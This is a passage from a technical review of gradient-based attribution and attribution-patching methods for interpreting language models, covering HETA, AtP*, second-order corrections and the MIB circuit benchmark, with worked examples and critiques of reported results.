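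The problem is worse for integrated gradients, because its path begins with a text made of zero vectors. Liu and colleagues plotted the gradient norms along the path for the example about political leanings. When the embeddings were at about 1 per cent of full size, the norms were large and concentrated on the first positions, falling off roughly exponentially through the text. Partway along the path, function words such as "and" often had the highest norms. The final map gave so much weight to early tokens that "Columbia" no longer stood out. Integrated gradients also took about twenty times as much computation as a single gradient.

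This is the language-model version of the problem with dim images, where the path passes through inputs that training never covered.

A high score for a sink can be accurate. If removing the first token disrupts the model's attention, the output is sensitive to that token, and a method that ranked it highly will do better on a removal test. The 5 per cent setting removes only three tokens from a passage of 60, so including one sink could affect the result considerably. However, the score is not evidence that the model used the token's meaning. Comparing the map with maps for unrelated texts of the same length would help to reveal scores that come from position alone.

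### Curvature and flat regions

Jacobian Scopes are still local gradients. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* argues that gradients miss influence in flat regions, and that integrated gradients misses it too if the whole path is flat. Its solution is to combine three measurements for each token i:

scoreᵢ = Mᵢ(βSᵢ + γIᵢ)

Mᵢ estimates how much information flows from the token to the predicted position by combining attention weights across layers with the sizes of the vectors that the heads pass on. The Mᵢ values add up to 1 over all tokens. Sᵢ measures curvature, and Iᵢ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after masking the token. Both weights, β and γ, are 0.5 in the experiments.

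The curvature term uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the target word's log-probability with respect to the embeddings. This matrix is too large to compute in full, so HETA multiplies it by random vectors of +1s and −1s placed at token i, adds up the absolute values of the result at the same token, and averages over several draws. The main formula therefore measures curvature within one token's embedding and leaves out interactions between tokens, although an appendix defines the term to include them.

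Curvature does not solve the problem in HETA's own examples. The ReLU from the discussion of integrated gradients has a second derivative of zero in its flat region, just as its slope is zero there. The other example is the smooth function log(1 + eᶻ) at a strongly negative z. At z = −5, its slope is 0.0067 and its second derivative is 0.0066, even though raising z to 5 would increase the output by 5. Curvature adds information where the slope is zero but the function bends, as at the bottom of the curve x². On a plateau, only a larger change can reveal the influence, and HETA's masking term makes such a change.

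HETA's curvature term is also closer to Fisher Scope than the two papers suggest. The second derivatives of a log-probability with respect to the logits form the matrix −(diag(p) − ppᵀ), which is the core of F with its sign reversed. HETA can approximate the Hessian by ignoring the curvature of the network before the logits. Both methods then score a token by the size of the same matrix, JₜᵀFJₜ. Fisher Scope reduces this matrix to one direction and drops the eigenvalue, while HETA adds up absolute values, so HETA's term still shrinks as the prediction becomes confident.

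### HETA's results

HETA scored higher than every method it was compared with in its main experiments on four models, from Qwen2.5-3B to Llama-3.1 70B. Its lead varies greatly with the test, for example on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

| Test on GPT-J | Integrated gradients | Best other rival | HETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-NC, LongRA | 1.87 | 2.05 | 10.3 |
| Deletion, LongRA | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
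| Insertion, LongRA | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Evidence labels (DSA) | −0.34 | 3.60 | 4.80 |

LongRA tests whether a model connects related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", across distracting sentences. Deletion and insertion are ordinary removal tests, in which HETA barely beat GiLOT, a method based on optimal transport. The fivefold lead came from Soft-NC, which removes each token with a probability equal to its importance score and measures the change in the predicted distribution.

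Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that Soft-NC and its companion Soft-NS are unfair to methods with low average scores. Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, so a method with higher scores keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and plain gradients kept 21, and the random scores got the better Soft-NS result (0.132 compared with 0.087). In Soft-NC, higher scores remove more words, which can inflate the change in output.

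Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes the expected number of kept words the same for every method, and they repeat the test for a range of expected numbers. With the correction, plain gradients, input × gradient and integrated gradients did about equally well. Their average Soft-NS results on five datasets were between 0.500 and 0.504 for one model and between 0.458 and 0.467 for another, while random scores got 0.427 and 0.365. On Soft-NC, the three methods clearly beat random scores for only one of the two models. Huang and Chan did not test HETA, so it is unknown whether its fivefold lead would survive the correction. The HETA paper also reports negative Soft-NS values, which are impossible under Huang and Chan's definition, so it must use a different scale.

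The evidence labels come from 2,000 paragraphs, each of which joins part of a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the tokens needed for the answer, and the test uses only the tokens that both marked. Two human experts checked 200 paragraphs and found that about 93 per cent of the labels were correct and that they covered about 88 per cent of the tokens the experts considered necessary. The labels are therefore reasonably accurate about which words a reader needs, but the model being explained may have used other words.

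The DSA score is the share of importance on the labelled tokens minus the share on the story. By this definition it can't exceed 1, yet the reported values reach 5.10, so at most the ranking of the methods is usable. Position also affects the ranking, because the science passage always comes second. This helps methods that favour recent tokens and hurts those that give high scores to attention sinks, which may be why integrated gradients scored below zero. Reversing the two passages in half of the examples would have tested this.

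The paper's ablations suggest that curvature, for which HETA is named, contributes less than the method's other parts. Removing curvature did less damage than removing any other part on all six measures, averaged over the four models. In a test that replaced the answer with a plausible alternative, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.53 without curvature, 0.49 without masking and 0.45 without the attention-based factor. In a separate experiment, replacing curvature with squared gradients lowered the score on an ordinary removal test from 0.61 to 0.52.

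That replacement also cut the time for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens from 455 to 240 seconds. For texts of 2,048 tokens, full HETA took 1,230 seconds, and a version that approximates the Hessian and processes the text in overlapping windows took 580. These times are only a rough guide, since the paper gives the same 455 seconds for texts of 1,024 tokens. Masking every token separately adds a forward pass per token, whereas each Jacobian Scope needs one backward pass for the whole text.

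Neither paper tests the other's method, and the results of their removal tests on Qwen2.5-3B are not directly comparable because they use different datasets. As HETA argues, a zero gradient does not prove that a token is unimportant. However, in most of Liu and colleagues' tests, removing the tokens with the largest norms caused falls several times larger than removing random tokens did, which would be unexpected if flat regions regularly made gradients unreliable in language models. Gradients may still miss some influential tokens in flat regions, because those tests do not show that the low-ranked tokens are unimportant.

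For a first ranking, Fisher Scope has better evidence and takes far less compute. Masking a few low-ranked tokens, alone and in groups, could then show whether the gradient missed any influence. This check does not use gradients, so it also works on a closed model that returns probabilities. GIM, which corrects gradients for saturation inside attention, also has token-level results.

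## Attribution patching: testing hidden gradients against interventions

Masking tokens is one way to check gradient scores at the input. Activation patching is the corresponding check for hidden parts of a model, such as neurons or attention heads. It copies a part's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. This change is the true effect of the replacement, so it can serve as a reference for scores based on hidden gradients.

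### The gradient estimate

Let a be the part's activation in the first run and a′ its activation in the second. The metric M turns the model's output into a single number, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If M(a) is the metric as a function of this one activation, the patching effect is

M(a′) − M(a)

Neel Nanda's attribution patching estimates this effect to first order, using the gradient from the first run:

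M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Measuring each effect exactly takes a separate forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

The formula is related to gradient times activation. If a′ is zero and M is the training error, it becomes the relevance score that Mozer and Smolensky used to prune networks.

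### One specific change

The hidden gradient norm gives the largest first-order effect of any small change to a part. Patching makes one particular change, which may point in a direction that hardly affects the output. Suppose that parts A and B have two activations each and that

M = 6a₁ + 8a₂ + 0.5b₁

| | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (6, 8) | (0.5, 0) |
| Hidden gradient norm | 10 | 0.5 |
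| Change between the prompts | (4, −3) | (6, 0) |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 3 |
| True patching effect | 0 | 3 |

Part A's norm is twenty times part B's, but patching A has no effect, because its two activations contribute 24 and −24. The estimates are exact only because M is linear.

With real prompts, a zero effect can have a simpler cause. One of Kramár and colleagues' prompts begins "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar" and continues "Michael gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Jessica". In the second prompt, Ashley gives the drink. A language model that processes text from left to right computes identical activations in both runs before the changed name, so patching the position of "Jessica" has no effect. This zero shows only that the activations there do not differ between the two prompts. The gradient norm at that position can still be large if the model copies the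 answer from it.

Copying part of a change can also have a larger effect than copying all of it. In part A, copying only the first activation raises M by 24. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular pieces of a change add up to the effect of the whole. One piece therefore has a larger effect than the whole when the combined effect of the other pieces is in the opposite direction. They found such excesses in published results for distributed alignment search, a method that learns which piece of a hidden vector to copy. On the CausalGym benchmark, its scores were typically two to three times those for copying the whole vector. They attribute most such excesses to a training objective that rewards larger effects. The gradient norm has a similar bias because it always measures sensitivity along the steepest direction.

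### The choice of metric

Attribution patching fails completely with some metrics, such as the KL divergence from the model's original prediction (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*). The gradient of this metric is zero in the original run, so the method estimates that every part has zero effect. Fisher Scope avoids this by using the second-order term.

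The metric also has to match the behaviour that the intervention tests. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, studied translations in which the right word depends on an earlier sentence, such as a German pronoun whose gender must match a noun in that sentence. They forced an attention head to give 99 per cent of its attention to an informative word, then checked whether the model preferred the right translation more often. They ranked the interventions by the gradient at the attention weights to predict which would help, and scored each ranking by its average precision, which is 1 when all the helpful interventions come first.

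For EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the gradient of the right word's log-probability had an average precision of 0.005. Subtracting the log-probability of the strongest wrong word raised this to 0.444. A loss that also ignores examples on which the model is already right by a wide margin reached 0.536. The log-probability of the right word alone may do badly because many heads make the right word and its alternatives more likely together, which does not change the model's preference.

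### Estimated and measured effects

Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with the effects of real interventions in a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. They patched the connections between components one at a time. A straight line fitted to the estimates explained 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The line had a slope of 0.531, from which they conclude that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

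The slope doesn't support that conclusion. In an ordinary regression, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so for the slope to be about a half, the two standard deviations must have been almost equal. The slope is that low because the estimates scatter widely around the true effects, and this scatter would lower it even if the estimates were right on average.

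Some individual estimates were too large. For the most extreme ones, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from a to a′ and plotted the metric. The curve was steepest at the start and then flattened, so extrapolating from the initial slope exaggerated the total change. Inaccurate estimates can still give a useful ranking. On two of three tasks, ranking connections by these estimates was better than a search based on real patching at recovering the connections that earlier manual studies had identified.

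### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues investigated false negatives, which are parts with a large true effect but a small estimated one. They were less concerned about false positives because patching the top-ranked parts soon reveals them, whereas finding every false negative could require patching every part.

One cause is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. When only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid function of its score relative to the alternatives. If this relative score is 8 in the first run and 0 in the second, the weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.5. The sigmoid's slope at 8 is only 0.000335, as in Network B, so the linear estimate of the fall is 8 × 0.000335, or about 0.003, while the actual fall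 is about 0.5.

The remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly with the patched key or query, and to use a gradient only for the rest of the network:

(w′ − w) · ∂M/∂w

Here w is the vector of attention weights in the first run, and w′ is the vector of weights after the patch. Doing this for all the keys and queries together takes less computation than two forward passes.

False negatives can also arise when two effects nearly cancel. A neuron may affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4, the true total is 1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 25 per cent makes it −5, and the estimated total becomes 0. GradDrop addresses this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. It requires one extra backward pass for each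 layer, and the averaged score doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative.

AtP* combines GradDrop with the exact softmax. Kramár and colleagues tested it on four Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find and verify the parts with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that did not use gradients, such as patching parts one by one or in random groups, and AtP* had fewer false negatives than plain attribution patching. On a factual prompt about cities, most of the improvement for attention in the largest model came from the exact softmax.

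The evidence that GradDrop works by preventing cancellation is less consistent. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons for which it corrected severe underestimates. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which points to strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain its underestimate. GradDrop also helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation often depends on the prompt. They therefore recommend the full method for single pairs of prompts, the exact softmax alone for attention over many prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many prompts.

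These tests measured how well the methods rank parts, not how accurately they estimate the size of each effect. They also covered only small parts such as neurons and the vectors inside attention heads. Kramár and colleagues expect the effects of larger parts to be harder to approximate, since replacing a whole residual vector usually changes the network's state much more.

### Layer normalisation and gradient size

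Before a transformer block uses a hidden vector, layer normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its own size. Suppose that the rest of the network uses h only after this step. Multiplying h by a positive number c then has no effect on the output:

f(ch) = f(h)

Differentiating both sides with respect to c, at c = 1, gives

h · ∇f(h) = 0

Differentiating with respect to h instead gives c∇f(ch) = ∇f(h), so

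∇f(ch) = ∇f(h) / c

Multiplying a vector by ten therefore divides the gradient norm by ten without changing the output. For example, let f be the first entry of h/‖h‖. At h = (3, 4), f is 0.6 and the gradient is (0.128, −0.096), with a norm of 0.16. At h = (30, 40), f is still 0.6, but the gradient norm is 0.016.

These equations hold almost exactly for the final residual stream, which the model normalises before it computes the logits. They deviate only because of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In earlier layers the equations are approximate, because the residual connection carries h past each block without normalising it, so a longer h makes the contributions of later blocks relatively smaller.

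Activation size can therefore distort comparisons of hidden gradient norms between tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token's residual vector in GPT-2 Medium reaches a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. Other things being equal, its gradient norm would be about a tenth of theirs. If residual vectors grow longer with depth, gradient norms can shrink from layer to layer for the same reason.

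Multiplying the gradient norm by the activation norm, as NormGrad does, cancels c. Gradient times activation is not useful for the whole final residual vector, because by the second equation it is zero there for every prompt.

Attribution patching doesn't have this scale problem, because a′ − a grows by the same factor as the gradient shrinks. But it can miss the effect of a change in direction. With the same f as before, if a = (1, 0) and a′ has the same length but lies at an angle θ to a, the true effect is cos θ − 1, which is −1 at a right angle. The gradient at (1, 0) is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0 at every angle.

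One proposed remedy is to treat the length in the denominator as a constant during the backward pass. This makes the estimate exact in the example but introduces an error when the length changes. If a′ = (2, 0), the true effect is 0 but the estimate is 1. Kramár and colleagues analysed the normalised vector as a whole and found that fixing the denominator helps when a and a′ have equal lengths. It also usually helps when the angle between them is over 60 degrees, but often hurts when they are close together. They expected it to help with whole residual vectors but did not test this on a language model.

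### GPT-2 without layer normalisation

Nanda had called layer normalisation "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for attribution patching, and Baroni and colleagues tested whether it was the main source of error. They replaced its varying denominator with a fixed number, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuned GPT-2 after each replacement. The resulting models performed almost as well as the originals. In GPT-2 Small, the loss on web text was 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a model fine-tuned for equally long with normalisation in place.

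They then patched the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small, using 480 prompts that the model must complete with the right name. For each layer, they added up the absolute errors of attribution patching over all token positions and subtracted the total for the model without normalisation from the total for the fine-tuned control. A positive difference would mean that removing normalisation had reduced the error. The mean difference over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so accuracy did not improve.

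A second measurement confirmed that they had removed the nonlinearity. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component adds to a logit, excluding any effect through later components, and it approximates only the final normalisation step. Its average error was 49 per cent of the average effect in the original model and zero in the model without normalisation.

The result rules out layer normalisation as the main obstacle to accurate attribution patching in the modified model, and makes it an unlikely one in the original. It does not rule out some error from normalisation in the original, because fine-tuning also changed other parts of the network. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the first token's residual vector shrank to a length of 300 to 500. Other nonlinearities may also have become stronger as the network adapted. The experiment is not evidence against the effect of activation size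 on gradient norms, because it tested the product of the gradient and the change in activation, and a common rescaling of the activations cancels out of that product.

### A second-order correction

If layer normalisation is not responsible, the errors must come mainly from other curved functions, such as softmax and the neurons' activation functions. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the combined effect of this curvature. With δ = a′ − a and H the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, the error of attribution patching is

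M(a′) − M(a) − δ · ∂M/∂a = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The remainder is at most proportional to the cube of the length of δ if the second derivatives change smoothly. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate therefore removes the leading error for small changes. In the example of the rotating vector, this term is −½ sin² θ:

| Angle between a and a′ | True effect | First-order estimate | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
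| 30° | −0.134 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 60° | −0.5 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 90° | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Software can compute Hδ without building the whole matrix by differentiating the product of the gradient and δ, which takes one more backward pass. On Pythia-410M, the time per prompt rose from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path from a to a′ into K equal steps and correct each one, which should reduce the error bound by a factor of K².

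The quoted time assumes that one calculation covers all the components, which can mix their effects. Suppose M = h₁h₂, both activations are 0, and the second prompt changes both to 1. Patching either one alone has no effect. But if δ contains both changes, each component's share of ½ δᵀHδ is 0.5, because the term includes their interaction. Avoiding this requires a separate calculation for each component or an approximation that removes the interactions.

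The gains varied greatly with the type of component. The table gives median errors relative to the true effect, in per cent.

| Component | Model | Attribution patching | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | GPT-2 Small | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Attention heads | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Attention heads | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| Neurons, before the activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2 | 11.7 |
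| Neurons, after the activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 Small | 42.1 | 14.2 |
| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4 | 13.6 |

Zhang and Wang's results for neurons suggest that the activation function itself causes most of the error in the estimate. Patching a neuron just before or just after this function has the same true effect, but the estimate's median error falls from 35.2 to 4.3 per cent when the gradient is taken after it. Zhang and Wang conclude instead that the error comes mainly from the network after the patched part, not from the part's own nonlinearity. Taking the gradient after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues did, is more accurate than applying the second-order correction before it, and needs no extra computation.

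Their main evidence for the opposite view is that a correction based on the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750 per cent. If the neuron computes u(z) and the rest of the network computes D(u), the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = D″(u) · u′(z)² + D′(u) · u″(z)

The correction they describe, ½ u″(z)δ², leaves out the factor D′(u). It therefore has the wrong scale and possibly the wrong sign, so its failure does not show that the neuron's own curvature is unimportant.

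Attention heads are patched after the softmax, so the error must arise later in the network. In GPT-2, the second derivatives varied much more along the patch in the first layer than in the last, which is consistent with fewer nonlinear steps following a late layer. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend. In Pythia-410M, the heads with large corrections relative to their first-order estimates were concentrated in layers 11 to 15 on the name task.

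Zhang and Wang also measured the error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

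On the name task, a single correction more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M, because the activations changed too much for a second-order estimate. Five steps reduced the error to 18.0 per cent, below that of plain attribution patching. On the factual task, most of the error remained even after five steps.

Curvature is unlikely to explain all of the remaining error. Integrated gradients along the path from a to a′ should approach the true patching effect as the number of steps grows, but for Pythia-410M on the name task, the error was 17.3 per cent with ten steps and 18.5 per cent with 35. Unless the metric changes very sharply between steps, part of the error must come from another source, such as numerical precision or a mismatch between the gradient calculation and the intervention.

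The correction can still change which components look important. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which detects repeated words, had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Across all heads, though, the rank correlation between the estimated and true effects hardly changed, from 0.568 to 0.567.

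Zhang and Wang also report that their correction beat AtP* on attention heads in Pythia-410M, with an error of 1.0 per cent, compared with 2.9 for AtP* and 4.4 for plain attribution patching. This comparison is not a reliable test of AtP*, because they wrote their own version of it, which they describe as linearising the softmax, whereas the original recomputes it exactly. They also patched the heads' outputs, while the exact softmax is meant for keys and queries.

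### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

Another approach measures some of the errors directly and uses them to correct the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the errors for many components have the same sign on a given prompt. Their method patches a small sample of components, takes the median error and adds it to the estimates for the unpatched components. It uses the remaining budget for exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

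With 256 exact patches per layer, this reduced the mean error on Gemma-2-9B neurons by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The shift adds the same number to the estimate for every unpatched component, which leaves the order of their signed estimates unchanged, so it improves the sizes of the estimated effects more than their ranking.

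Errors also recur from one prompt to the next. In an example from GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error, and a component's error on one set of prompts closely predicted its error on another. Zhang and colleagues used this pattern to correct average effects on a factual task in two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They calibrated the correction on separate prompts, and it reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79 per cent without any patching on the prompts under study. They project that the calibration will save more computation than it uses within a few thousand prompts of the same task.

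## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: input paths, activation paths and corrected gradients

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests rankings of hidden components by keeping the highest-ranked ones and replacing all the others. This shows what happens when many parts of a model change together, which patching one part at a time does not. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark to compare many methods, including two that score the same hidden components but take gradients along different paths, one blending two inputs and the other blending two sets of hidden activations.

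### Circuits and the faithfulness curve

The benchmark represents a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (the feed-forward layers of a transformer). Each edge carries the output of one node to the input of a later one. A circuit is a subset of this graph that is supposed to perform a particular task.

The four models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering school science questions from an easy and a hard set. Not every model can do every task. GPT-2 Small, for example, gets 92 per cent of the name prompts right but only 3 per cent of the science questions. Excluding the tasks a model cannot do leaves 11 combinations of model and task, if addition and subtraction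 count as one task.

Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual partner. The name prompts follow the same pattern as the earlier one about Michael and Jessica. In the counterfactual prompt a third person is the giver, which leaves no reason to prefer either of the first two names. To test a circuit, the benchmark runs the model on the original prompt but gives every edge outside the circuit its activation from the counterfactual run. The faithfulness of circuit C is

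f(C) = (M(C) − M(∅)) / (M(N) − M(∅))

Here M is the difference between the logits of the original and counterfactual answers, N is the whole model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every edge replaced. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's logit difference, and 1 means it matches the whole model.

Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the edges. The area under the resulting curve is the method's integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), and higher is better.

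### What CPR rewards

If every circuit built from a ranking matched the whole model exactly, the ranking's CPR would be about 1, but many methods score well above that. Some components lower the logit of the right answer, so a circuit without them can favor that answer more strongly than the whole model does. For example, if M is 3 for the whole model, 0 for the empty circuit and 6 for such a circuit, that circuit's faithfulness is 2. Methods therefore get a higher CPR for separating helpful components from harmful ones, which requires signed scores.

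Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, criticise CPR for having no upper limit, which lets very high faithfulness at one circuit size hide failures at others. They also point out that large circuits dominate the area under the faithfulness curve. Of the benchmark's ten circuit sizes, the one with half the edges has 40 per cent of the total weight, while all those with 2 per cent of the edges or fewer have 3.4 per cent between them. A random ranking scores about 0.25 only because faithfulness must reach 1 once every edge is included.

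Researchers usually want to study small circuits. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) looked for circuits that contained 1 to 2 per cent of the model's edges and recovered at least 85 per cent of its performance. A method could be good at finding such circuits and gain almost nothing on CPR.

The benchmark's second measure, CMD, is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so it penalises circuits with faithfulness above 1 as well as those below it. For CMD, Mueller and colleagues rank components by the absolute values of their scores. This ranking is the closest the benchmark comes to an unsigned score such as a gradient norm.

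### Two paths for the gradient

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so patching each one separately is slow. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together. For an edge from node u to node v, its score is

(hᵤ − hᵤ′) · ∂M/∂iᵥ

where hᵤ and hᵤ′ are u's outputs on the original and counterfactual prompts and iᵥ is the input to v. The only difference from ordinary attribution patching is that the gradient comes from the receiving end of the edge. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, this score underestimates an edge's effect when the function is flat around the original prompt.

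Hanna and colleagues addressed this by applying the idea of integrated gradients at the input. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in five steps, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients at v's input. They multiply this average by the same difference, hᵤ − hᵤ′. Each blend changes the activations throughout the network, as a real change of input would. The blends also allow KL divergence as the metric, which plain attribution patching can't use.

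The activation path instead blends the hidden activations of one layer at a time. The earlier layers keep their original values, and the later layers recompute theirs from the blend. Every layer needs its own path, so with five steps per path, a 32-layer model requires 160 runs instead of five.

Two small examples show how the paths can give different results. In each, the input x rises from 0 in the counterfactual run to 1 in the original.

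In the first example, two components in different layers each copy the input, so h₁ = x and h₂ = x, and M = min(h₁ + h₂, 1). This is Network A with its redundant parts moved inside the model. In the original run, h₁ + h₂ = 2, so both gradients are zero. An activation path for h₁ holds h₂ at 1, so M stays constant and h₁ scores 0. For the same reason, h₂ also scores 0. Along the input path, both components rise and M grows until x = ½, so each gradient averages ½ and each component scores ½.

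In the second example, a single component switches on early, with h = min(10x, 1) and M = min(2h, 1). The activation path gives it the correct score of 1. Along the input path, h almost immediately reaches the range where M is flat, so the average gradient of M with respect to h is only 0.1.

| | Two redundant components | One component that switches early |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 and 0 | 0 |
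| Activation path | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Input path | ½ and ½ | 0.1 |
| Effect of patching each alone | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Effect of patching all together | 1 | 1 |

The input-path method gets the second example wrong because it multiplies an average gradient by the total change in activation. Conductance instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation over that step, which gives the correct score of 1. Arora and colleagues call the input-path formula mathematically incorrect but found that the two methods strongly agree on the benchmark, so components that switch this abruptly may be rare.

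### Results for the two paths

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) averages the CPR scores over the 11 combinations and adds its own method, GIM, which changes how the gradient itself is computed. The table gives the averages and the scores for four of the combinations.

| Score for each edge | Average | Names, Gemma-2 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Easy science, Gemma-2 | Hard science, Llama-3.1 |
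|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Plain gradient | 0.93 | 1.29 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.82 |
| Activation path | 1.30 | 2.07 | 0.77 | 1.70 | 0.63 |
| Input path | 1.56 | 3.20 | 1.16 | 1.53 | 0.98 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 3.54 | 2.47 | 2.36 | 1.65 |

The input path beat the plain gradient in all 11 combinations. It beat the activation path in nine, tied in one and lost in one, but about two fifths of its average lead over the activation path comes from Gemma-2 on the name task. The activation path did worse than the plain gradient in four combinations, though it takes far more computation.

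The order was the same on the benchmark's private test set, where the averages were 0.89, 1.23 and 1.47. Results for the hard science questions were less stable. The input path's score with Llama-3.1 fell from 0.98 on the public set to 0.31 on the private one, barely above random.

Mueller and colleagues do not isolate the reason the input path does better. It may help that this path moves all the layers together, as in the example with redundant components, while the activation path changes one layer and leaves the input unchanged. The benchmark also replaces many edges at once, so a gradient from a run in which everything has partly changed may better predict the result.

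The scores for exact patching partly fit this explanation. Exact patching measures each edge's true individual effect by patching every edge separately, yet on Qwen-2.5 it scored 1.21 on names and 0.85 on colours, compared with 1.63 and 1.16 for the input path. Mueller and colleagues suggest that individual effects may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. They also used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which could have lowered its scores. On GPT-2 Small, however, exact patching scored 2.30, the best result of all the methods they tested.

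The two paths gave the opposite result on a model with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to complete names using a circuit they had specified, then measured how often each method ranked an edge in the circuit above an edge outside it. The activation path did so 81 per cent of the time, the plain gradient 73 per cent and the input path 71 per cent. This is evidence against treating the input path as the better choice in general, although it comes from only one small model, and Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can overlap closely with a reference circuit without being faithful. They also report that the two paths performed similarly in their own experiments, and they prefer the input path mainly for its speed.

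The two paths and the plain gradient score similarly on CMD, averaging 0.07 for the input path, 0.08 for the plain gradient and 0.10 for the activation path. A score of 0 is best, and a random ranking scores over 0.7. The choice of path therefore matters most when the sign of a component's effect is important.

### Attention self-repair

Edin and colleagues argue that gradients mismeasure importance inside attention for a reason that averaging along a path does not directly address. An attention head gives position j a score aⱼ, which softmax converts to a weight sⱼ. The head's output is the weighted sum of one value vector per position. The logit being explained is z, and its gradient with respect to the weight at position k is gₖ = ∂z/∂sₖ.

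As in the attention classifiers, raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others. The chain rule adds up these changes, each multiplied by its gradient:

∂z/∂aⱼ = gⱼsⱼ(1 − sⱼ) − Σₖ≠ⱼ gₖsₖsⱼ

The weights add up to 1, so 1 − sⱼ is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this sum gives

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Each term compares position j with another position that receives attention. If all the positions with substantial attention weight affect the output in the same way, the differences are zero and the gradient vanishes.

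Suppose that the weights are [0.5, 0.5, 0], the values are [1, 1, 0], and z is the head's output, 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1. The gradients with respect to the weights equal the values, so for the first score

∂z/∂a₁ = 0.5 · [0.5 · (1 − 1) + 0 · (1 − 0)] = 0

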